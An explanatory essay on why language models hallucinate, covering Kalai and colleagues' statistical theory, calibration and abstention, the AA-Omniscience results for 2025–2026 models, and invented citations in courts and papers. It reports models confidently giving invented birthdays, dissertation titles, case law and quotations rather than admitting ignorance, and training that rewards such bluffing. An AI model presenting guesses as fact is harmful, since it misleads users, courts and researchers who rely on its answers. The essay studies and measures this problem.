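# Why language models state falsehoods confidently when they lack the answer, and whether understanding concepts can prevent it

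## What a confident false statement is and why readers miss it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue, which it learns to do from a very large body of existing text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer questions on almost any subject, usually well, but they sometimes give a fluent, specific and false answer when they should have said "I don't know". Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact.

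A simple question can be enough to produce a confident false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. On three attempts it returned "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three are wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Even a reader who didn't know the date could tell that at least two were wrong, because the three answers differ. But hardly anyone asks the same question three times. Someone who asked once would have seen a single date in the requested format, and the condition "if you know" would have made it look more trustworthy.

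The same researchers asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The dissertation dates from 2001 and has none of these titles, though a computer scientist in Kalai's field might well have chosen any of them. None of the models searched the web. The researchers ran both tests in May 2025, and models have improved since. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for a Google model on one test of factual questions.

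### How a model writes

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that it comes next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted lottery, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds of this. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

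P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reply in the birthday example consists of a day, a hyphen and a month, one token each. The model spreads its probability for the day over thirty-one candidates, none above 6 per cent, but sampling still picks one, here "15". The model then gives the hyphen a probability close to 1, because the prompt asked for a date format that always has one there. The text on the screen doesn't show the reader that the hyphen was nearly certain while the "15" was close to a random guess.

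The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, engineers run the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, which covers everything after that, engineers use worked examples, human preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Both stages contribute to hallucination, because pretraining leaves gaps in what the model has learned and post-training often rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues do not think that producing text one token at a time is also to blame. Their statistical argument applies to any program that engineers fit to the distribution of a language, however it produces sentences, and human speakers also produce one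 word at a time.

Pretraining rewards getting facts right, but the training text contains much more evidence about form than about particular facts. The format of a date, a dissertation title or a legal citation recurs very often, while a particular stranger's birthday may appear once or never. So a model learns the form far more reliably than the content, and it can produce the form whether or not it has the content. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes next-token training as favouring fluency and plausibility over factual accuracy for much the same reason. In people, fluency is at least weak evidence of knowledge, because someone who easily uses the vocabulary of tax law has probably spent time on the subject, and someone making it up tends to stumble. A model's true and invented answers are equally fluent, so fluency doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

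### What counts as a hallucination

A lie requires a speaker who believes one thing and says another in order to mislead. Nothing in the birthday test suggests that DeepSeek-V3 held the right date and withheld it; three different wrong dates look much more like three draws from a spread of guesses. (Models can also produce statements that contradict information they do hold. Researchers study that as deception, and it is a separate problem.)

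If many web pages state that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that repeats the claim has learned its training text accurately, and the error comes from the text. But presumably nobody had ever written that Kalai was born on 15 June before a model stated it.

In a reasoning mistake, the model has the information it needs but works out the answer incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer, one, can be read off the question, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3, and two other assistants did no better, with answers as high as 7. The boundary isn't sharp, since their paper also classes the miscount as a hallucination, an "intrinsic" one that contradicts the prompt, as opposed to an "extrinsic" one that contradicts the training data or the outside world. The distinction still seems worth keeping, because more careful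 working can correct a miscount but can't supply a birthday that the model never learned.

Some critics object to the word "hallucination" because in psychology it means a false perception, and a model answering a question about a dissertation is not perceiving anything. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for when patients with damaged memories fill a gap with an invented recollection, without intending to deceive anyone. That fits the birthday case better, though it still borrows from human psychology. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On their view, a model is always indifferent to truth, so even its true statements are true only by accident. They seem right that a model can be fluent whether or not what it says is true, but calling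 its accuracy accidental seems too strong. A model that gets most questions on a subject right is not doing so by accident, and post-training can reward correct answers directly.

Judges also disagree about the term "hallucination". Counsel's *Fake cases* quotes an Australian federal judge, Wheatley J, who complained in 2025 that the term "seeks to legitimise the use of AI" and that the references it describes are simply fabricated. It also quotes three Californian appeal judges who found the word "particularly apt", because the attorney takes the invention as real and repeats it to a court. Researchers still use "hallucination".

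### Confidence, calibration and abstention

"Confident" can refer to the probability a model computes, the confidence it states, or the confidence its tone conveys, and these can easily differ.

The computed probability is the chance the model assigns to a particular piece of text, such as the 6 per cent or less for "15" in the example above. People using a chat window do not normally see it. It also depends on the wording. "15 June", "June 15th" and "the fifteenth of June" split the probability of a single claim, so a low probability for one sentence need not mean much doubt about the claim.

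Stated confidence, which researchers call verbalised confidence, is a phrase or figure in the answer, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "80 per cent". The model generates it token by token, like the rest of the answer, and it may not match the computed probability.

A reader picks up tone from a flat declarative sentence, a professional register or an exact figure. Kalai and colleagues compare models to exam students who bluff, and point out that bluffs are often overly specific, such as "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would have been safer. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual essay on AI errors as a form of misinformation, suggests that an authoritative style may invite trust or shallow reading. The essay offers this as a conjecture and does not measure readers' responses, though it is hard to see why it would be false. The reply "15-06" stated no confidence, and the model probably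 computed very little confidence in it, but a bare date in answer to a prompt that said "if you know" sounds certain.

A computed or stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at 70 per cent if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. If it rains on only 50, she is overconfident. Her calibration can't be judged from a single day, because a 70 per cent chance of rain allows for either a wet day or a dry one.

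A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but is no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. Likewise, a model with no information about a person's birthday could offer any date and give its confidence as 1 in 365. It would be wrong almost every time, but it would mislead nobody.

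Abstention is a reply that declines to answer for lack of knowledge, such as "I don't know". It differs from a refusal on safety grounds, where the model may well have the information. To abstain sensibly, a model needs a usable signal of its own uncertainty and a confidence threshold below which it gives no answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so it should be much higher for a question about a drug dose than for one in a pub quiz.

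### Why the errors escape notice

Readers judge most text by its surface because they don't have time to check it, and for most of history this worked fairly well. A lawyer who saw a case name, a volume number and a clear statement of principle could assume that somebody had looked the case up. Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, describes AI systems presenting law that does not exist with these same features.

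The details are plausible as well. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It found that when an invented reference names a real researcher, that person tends to be prominent, with 68.8 per cent more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that the fabricated ones list fewer authors. A classifier that used only the bibliographic text scored 0.876 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But these differences show up across many references, and no reader would suspect a single reference because it listed two authors.

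A false statement is also easy to miss when most of the statements around it are true, as with invented references. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its level before language models came into wide use, and treated the excess as invented. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. The estimate is probably too low, because the method catches only titles that do not exist. The invented references are thinly spread. On the preprint server arXiv, the share of papers with a few untraceable references (a tenth of the list or less) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more rose by only 0.1. If one reference in a list of fifty is false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one in ten chance of finding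 it.

Few reviewers seem to look up even five references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of invented references get past arXiv's moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references to journal publication, and 85.3 per cent of the invented references survived peer review and editing. Губайловский reports in the Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers found the newest models hardly ever invent references. Fewer may therefore enter new papers, but those already in print remain.

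Quotations are harder to check than references, as the American filmmaker and author Steven Rosenbaum found out in May 2026. His book *The Future of Truth*, on how AI affects the concept of truth, contained several quotations that AI tools had invented or attached to the wrong source. The New York Times asked him about them within a week of publication, and he confirmed the errors. The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett both objected to quotations attributed to them. The tools had altered only a few words of a quotation from Lee McIntyre, who said that the result did not misrepresent his views. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, marked in his notes what came from them and sent those claims to a fact-checker. But as the journalist Kyle Orland observed, fact-checkers are used to assuming that an author has copied a direct quotation word for word.

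AI-invented material should be hard to slip past a court, since the opposing side has a strong reason to look for it. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or at least implied that somebody had relied on such material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November. With a few exceptions, the database leaves out mere allegations, and it cannot include inventions that nobody caught, so it is of little use for estimating how many go unnoticed. Charlotin does not think courts have caught that many cases, all things considered.

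Legal training offers less protection than one might expect. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* puts attorneys at about 40 per cent of the American cases up to June 2026, with people representing themselves making up the rest. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned them, they filed what purported to be copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. More recent entries in Charlotin include a Georgia murder-case prosecutor's worst kind of week:

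 the state's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order that rested partly on invented case law, and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The database lists the trial judge alongside the prosecutor as a user of the AI material. In Québec a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the authorities in it did not exist.

The number of new cases does seem to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. Charlotin credits better models for most of the decline. Some of the remaining errors are harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's remark that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes a related error, in which a real case is cited for something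 it does not say. The case turns up in a legal database, and a quick skim may confirm that it concerns the right area of law, so readers can catch the error only by reading the opinion.

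## How often current models answer when they do not know

Audits of references and court filings find only the false statements that somebody checks. To measure how often a model answers when it should abstain, a tester must ask many questions with known answers and count abstentions separately from mistakes. Most tests of knowledge report only the share of correct answers, so a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". One exception with results for the newest models is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025 and revised in October 2026.

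### What AA-Omniscience asks

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. Each question has a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The company wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and it tested them on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough.

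The model works without web search or documents. It is told to give just the answer, but also told that if it doesn't know, "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This format leaves little room for a hedged answer such as "probably 24.8, but check", which a model might give in an ordinary chat. The test records whether a model answers or abstains, but not its tone or how confident it says it is.

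A second model then compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of a type of coke made from coal, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" is an abstention. The grading can be strict, so if a software library introduced a feature in version 1.5.0, "1.5" is incorrect. It is more lenient towards hedging. If a model replies that it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but then offers two names, the reply counts as an abstention, even if one of the names is right.

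Artificial Analysis reports three measures. If c is the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions, then:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model offered a wrong answer, out of those it failed to get right. A rate of 60 per cent does not mean that 60 per cent of the model's answers are false, because the calculation leaves out correct answers.

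### The results in December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. The model was run at "max", its highest setting for how much it reasons before answering.

The hallucination rate can be calculated from the accuracy and the net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67, so it answered 79 − 67 = 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is about 57 per cent of the 21 per cent it did not answer correctly. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 63 per cent. The next two settings down had accuracies of 78 and 77 per cent and net scores of 65 and 64, which give similar rates of 59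 and 57 per cent.

When the best-informed model on the test didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not, despite an instruction that abstaining was better. Someone using the model might care more about the error rate among replies that were plainly right or plainly wrong, which was 12 in 91, or about one in eight.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon on its high setting, had the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4 per cent. At that rate, Carbon gave wrong answers to at most about 4 per cent of the questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But Carbon also knew less, or at least answered less. Fable 5.2 had the three best net scores, so Carbon on this setting can't have scored above 64, and with so few wrong answers its accuracy can't have been above about 66 per cent. It must therefore have abstained or given a partial answer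 on roughly a third of the test or more, compared with about 9 per cent for Fable 5.2.

LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 per cent. It has 1.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which makes it tiny by current standards. It has presumably memorised very few of the specialised facts in the test, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure how many facts a model knows. The table compares Fable 5.2 with three invented models to show how this works.

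| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% |
| Cautious large model (invented) | 60 | 2 | 38 | 58 | 5% |
| Tiny model (invented) | 5 | 8 | 87 | −3 | 8% |
| Model that always abstains (invented) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would therefore have a perfect hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues point out that its net score of 0 would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. No real model came close to doing this, and even the model that declined most often attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

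A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. A model can keep its rate low by abstaining on many questions it would have answered correctly. This lowers its accuracy, but the published totals would look the same if it had not known those answers.

A high hallucination rate also doesn't prove bad judgement. Under the net score, an answer with probability q of being right adds q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, so answering raises the expected score whenever q is above one half. Suppose a model is certain of 70 answers in 100, is 60 per cent confident of another 20 and can only guess at the last 10. If it abstains on the other 30, its net score is 70 and its hallucination rate is zero. If it answers the middle 20, it should get about 12 right and 8 wrong, which raises its net score to 74 and its hallucination rate to 8 in 18, or 44 per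 cent. Some of Fable 5.2's wrong answers may well have been reasonable guesses of this kind, but the totals don't distinguish them from wild ones. Even a reasonable guess misleads a reader if the model presents it as fact.

### What has changed since the launch

When the test began, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36 per cent. The arithmetic used above for Fable 5.2 gives Opus a hallucination rate of 49 per cent, close to the published 48, so the method seems sound. xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5 on its high setting both had an accuracy of 39 per cent, the best at the time, but their net scores were lower than Opus's because they had higher hallucination rates, 64 and 81 per cent. Across the six domains, Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software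 engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science.

Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, the leading model's accuracy more than doubled and its share of wrong answers fell from about 31 per cent to 12. Its hallucination rate went from 48 per cent to around 57, but given rounding and different questions, that difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. The newer model gives far fewer wrong answers mainly because it can answer far more of the questions correctly. It seems no more likely to abstain on the questions it still can't answer.

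A developer can change that inclination quickly, as Google's models show. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the autumn, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4 per cent.

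Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience for 26 models. They range from 22 per cent, for a trial version of Grok 4.20, to 94 per cent, for OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B, and 15 of the models were above 80 per cent. These figures are easy to confuse with others in the chapter. Its highlights put them in the same paragraph as a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent, which comes from a separate test of whether models can tell knowledge from belief. The chapter also reports hallucination rates of 1.8 to 5.4 per cent for summaries of news articles, but those measure how often models invent material when they are given the source text. Stanford HAI says a lower rate implies a model that is "more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure". That is half right at best, because a 1.7-billion-parameter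 model can do well without knowing much.

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in October 2026, which slightly complicates the comparison with scores at launch. It removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with those it had made public, added new ones, and corrected faulty ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half the original number. Models score 2 points lower on it on average, with a median drop of 0.6, so easier questions do not explain the rise from 4.8 to 67. Hallucination rates may be more comparable across the versions than net scores are. Correct answers are not part of the hallucination rate formula, so removing a question that a model answered correctly does not change its rate. New and reworded questions can still change it.

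Rankings on the test change quickly. On 27 October Claude Opus 5.5 led the models measured, with a net score of 48. A day later Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon, on its high setting, in first place on AA-Omniscience, and Fable 5.2 overtook it in November. The setting can matter as well as the model. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article, gave Carbon a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, up from 4 per cent for Argon. Carbon's current rate is 4 per cent, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that the 11 refers to the high setting and the 4 to the medium one. If so, when Carbon reasoned for longer, it gave wrong answers to a larger share of the questions it couldn't get right.

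### Size and general capability

Among models whose parameters anyone can download, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly tended to rise with the number of parameters. Artificial Analysis suggested that size might also explain why Grok 4 led on accuracy at the launch, since Musk had said the model had 3 trillion parameters.

Hallucination rates showed no such pattern. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate, 51 per cent, was among the lowest at the time. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with only 9 billion parameters, also beat models of its own size and larger. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model by Anthropic's standards, had the lowest hallucination rate at the launch, 26 per cent, although its accuracy was only 16 per cent. This makes sense if models need parameters to store facts but learn whether to abstain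 mostly from how their developers train them. Jackson and colleagues conclude only that reliability depends on things other than scale.

General capability did not reliably predict net score either. Artificial Analysis measures capability with its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had bad net scores because they guessed often. Llama 3.1 405B did badly on the index but had a good net score.

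The link looks closer now, since Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the same model first on the Intelligence Index, with 65. But part of that link is built into the index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10 per cent of its weight and avoiding hallucination another 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by getting it to abstain, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain on an earlier version of the index to lower hallucinations. Even so, Argon scored only 50 when the current version of the index came out, 8 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The two models with the lowest hallucination rates are now highly capable and the third is tiny, so capability is still a much better guide to what a model knows than to whether it will admit ignorance.

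The test is limited to questions in English, and many of the sources are British or American. GPT-5 wrote the original questions, which could favour models from the same family, although GPT-5's own results suggest that any advantage was modest. The results also can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot errs on everyday questions, because the company picked questions that leading models find hard and allows no web search.

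### The same questions every day

Version 1.1 asks each model every question once. That is enough for an overall score, because scores hardly changed when Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on a sample of models. But individual answers can vary between runs even when the total is stable, because new errors can offset errors that disappear. A model can also give a different wrong answer each time. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date for Kalai's birthday on each attempt, so it would have scored zero every time.

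Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* looks for this kind of change. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and its staff marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-dateness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

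The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation surrounding some of the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Several stated a rule from one UK nation as though it applied in all four. Clear inconsistencies were rarer, with only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

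Conflicting answers, like Kalai's three birthdays, reveal an error even to a tester who doesn't know the truth, unless the facts changed between answers. But answers that agree can still be wrong, since a chatbot can repeat the same outdated benefit rate every day for ten weeks. Twenty-two questions are far too few for a reliable error rate. Many of the faults that Full Fact found also have little to do with guessing. A chatbot that gives last year's figure may have learned that figure correctly, and one that omits Scotland may have been trained on text that includes the Scottish rule. The study does show how products that people use get ordinary, consequential questions wrong, which a test of expert trivia can't show.

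### A test with one subject

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in each reply himself. He chose his own biography partly because he is not famous and, as far as he knows, nobody else has his name. He lists results for 33 models, though he mentions 29 in the abstract.

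Thirteen models made no errors, among them GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2 made eight, Grok 4 nine and gpt-oss-20b at least ten. Newer models did not always make fewer errors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none. The invented details resemble the false dissertation titles that models gave Kalai. Three models falsely said that Monperrus had won a prestigious European research grant, and others placed him in research groups that do not exist, with plausible acronyms such as SOFT and SWIT.

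Monperrus can be surer of the facts than any outside fact-checker, and he can spot small errors that almost anyone else would miss. But he tested only one prompt about one life, with one reply per model, and he collected the replies between April 2025 and February 2026, so none comes from the current generation. A raw count of errors also favours short replies. The shortest, from GPT-5 nano, contained no errors and was an eighth the length of the longest. At least six of the thirteen error-free models used phrases such as "I don't have", which suggests that some of them avoided errors by admitting the limits of their knowledge.

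GPT-5's clean record here seems to conflict with its 81 per cent hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience about three months later. The two tests may have run it on different settings, and a single biography could be luck. The form of the question probably matters too. A model writing a biography can leave out the year of a doctorate if it isn't sure, and the reader won't notice. When asked "In what year did he receive his doctorate?", it has to give a year or admit that it doesn't know.

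## Why training on true text still produces false statements

Training text contains many mistakes, and models repeat some of them. But Kalai and colleagues proved that even if the text had no errors, a model that learned it well in pretraining would still produce falsehoods wherever it couldn't tell true statements from false ones.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the whole distribution that its training text came from, including true statements that happen to be missing from the sample, and doing this well leads to errors. A program could avoid errors by answering every question with "I don't know" or by only reciting sentences from error-free text, but neither approach would match that distribution.

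### Using a language model to judge statements

Writing only true statements is in one sense harder than judging whether a statement is true, because a model must in effect reject every false statement it could have written instead. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using a language model to classify statements as true or false.

Imagine a test in which the task is to sort statements into valid and invalid. Half of them come from the training distribution, so they are all true, and common statements turn up more often than rare ones. The other half are plausible falsehoods, all equally likely. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise to reject it. (A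 model that spread all its probability evenly over the falsehoods would give each one exactly 1/|E|.) Then:

Generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false. The classification error rate is the share of the test that the rule sorts wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training distribution that the rule would accept.

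The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the rule can fail. One is accepting a falsehood. Falsehoods make up half the test in equal shares, so each is 1/(2|E|) of it. The rule accepts a falsehood only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that share. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate.

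Now suppose the rule rejects some true statements that make up 30 per cent of the training distribution. They make up 15 per cent of the test, since only half of the test is true. If δ is zero, statements below the threshold also make up 30 per cent of the model's output. Very little of that output can be true, because there are few true statements below the threshold and each makes up at most 1/|E| of the model's output. So almost 30 per cent of what the model writes is false, which is again twice the 15 per cent.

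The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as an example with one birthday shows. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is one half. δ is zero because nothing passes the threshold. The inequality therefore gives a generation error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 363/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, and both figures are about 99.7 per cent.

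The same argument applies to answers to questions if |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| is the smallest number of false ones. It then proves little about true-or-false questions, because each has only one wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues cover those with a separate theorem.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The inequality would be false without the calibration term δ, because a program that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. So the argument depends on whether δ is small after pretraining.

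Suppose that statements above the threshold make up 60 per cent of the training distribution but only 50 per cent of the model's output. Raising the model's probabilities for all these statements by the same factor, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would make the training text more probable overall. Pretraining is designed to make such improvements. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the training loss (the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to each example) as that factor changes. The slope is zero at a minimum, so a sizeable δ means that a simple adjustment could still reduce the loss. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which seems safe for a modern model.

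This kind of calibration is weak because the shares have to match at only one threshold. Even a model that knew nothing and gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and the model was less so after reinforcement learning. The lower bound therefore applies most clearly to base models, and post-training can produce a model that the bound no longer constrains.

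### Facts with no pattern

Large models rarely misspell a word or forget to close a bracket, but they invent people's birthdays. In OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare two ways of labelling millions of photographs of pets. A program can learn to label new photographs reliably as "cat" or "dog". But if the labels are the pets' birthdays, even the most advanced program will always make errors, because a photograph doesn't show when a pet was born.

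A pet's birthday is an arbitrary fact. It follows no pattern, so it can only be memorised. In the mathematical version, the correct answer to each question is chosen at random from the possible answers, independently of the others, so knowing a million other birthdays doesn't help with the next one. If the model never saw the answer to a question, that answer might as well have been chosen after training finished. No rule can tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance on such questions, so the model's classification error rate on them is one half and its generation error rate is close to 1.

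How many errors this causes overall depends on how often such questions come up. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of frequency, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds in an unfamiliar forest, and 20 of them belong to species she has recorded only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 20 in 100. This is because only those 20 birds belong to species that would be new to someone who had seen just the other 99. Their share of the records therefore estimates how often a bird's species is new to someone who has already seen about that many birds.

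The same count works for facts. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. Replies of "I don't know" don't count as answers. Theorem 2 in Kalai and colleagues' paper states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

Error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unlucky sample.

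Take birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person and a singleton rate of 0.2. The table gives the lower bound before subtracting δ.

| Training examples | Questions answered once | 2/\|E\| | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20 million | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | None (below zero) |

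With fewer examples, the proof has to allow more for chance, so the minimum error rate it guarantees is lower. This does not mean that models trained on less data make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about 0.201 in the first row, so with that much data the singleton rate nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach.

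They summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. A model can still get the singletons right. The learner just mentioned memorises every answer it has seen, so it errs only on questions whose answers it has never seen, and the singletons only help to estimate how common those questions are. The rate is also a share of training examples, in which Einstein's birthday may appear thousands of times, so it carries over to users only if they ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. A chatbot should do better than the theorem suggests if people ask it mainly about celebrities, and much worse if they ask about their neighbours.

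Real facts are also rarely as random as they are in the model. A person's first language is easy to guess from their birthplace, and even a dissertation title depends partly on the field. Such clues should lower the error rate. Other differences from the model, such as mistakes in the training text or several ways of writing the same fact, probably raise it.

### Experiments with rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. That version does not cover questions or abstentions. In it, the hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear once (Miao and Kearns call these "monofacts"), minus miscalibration and some small terms.

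The first experiment used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film facts, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Varying how often facts repeated raised the monofact rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. It rose only half as fast as the monofact rate because miscalibration grew too. The result fits the theory, though a bigram model is a crude test of it. A model that chooses the year based only on the genre can garble a fact that appeared many times in its training data, so some of its errors probably don't come from missing knowledge.

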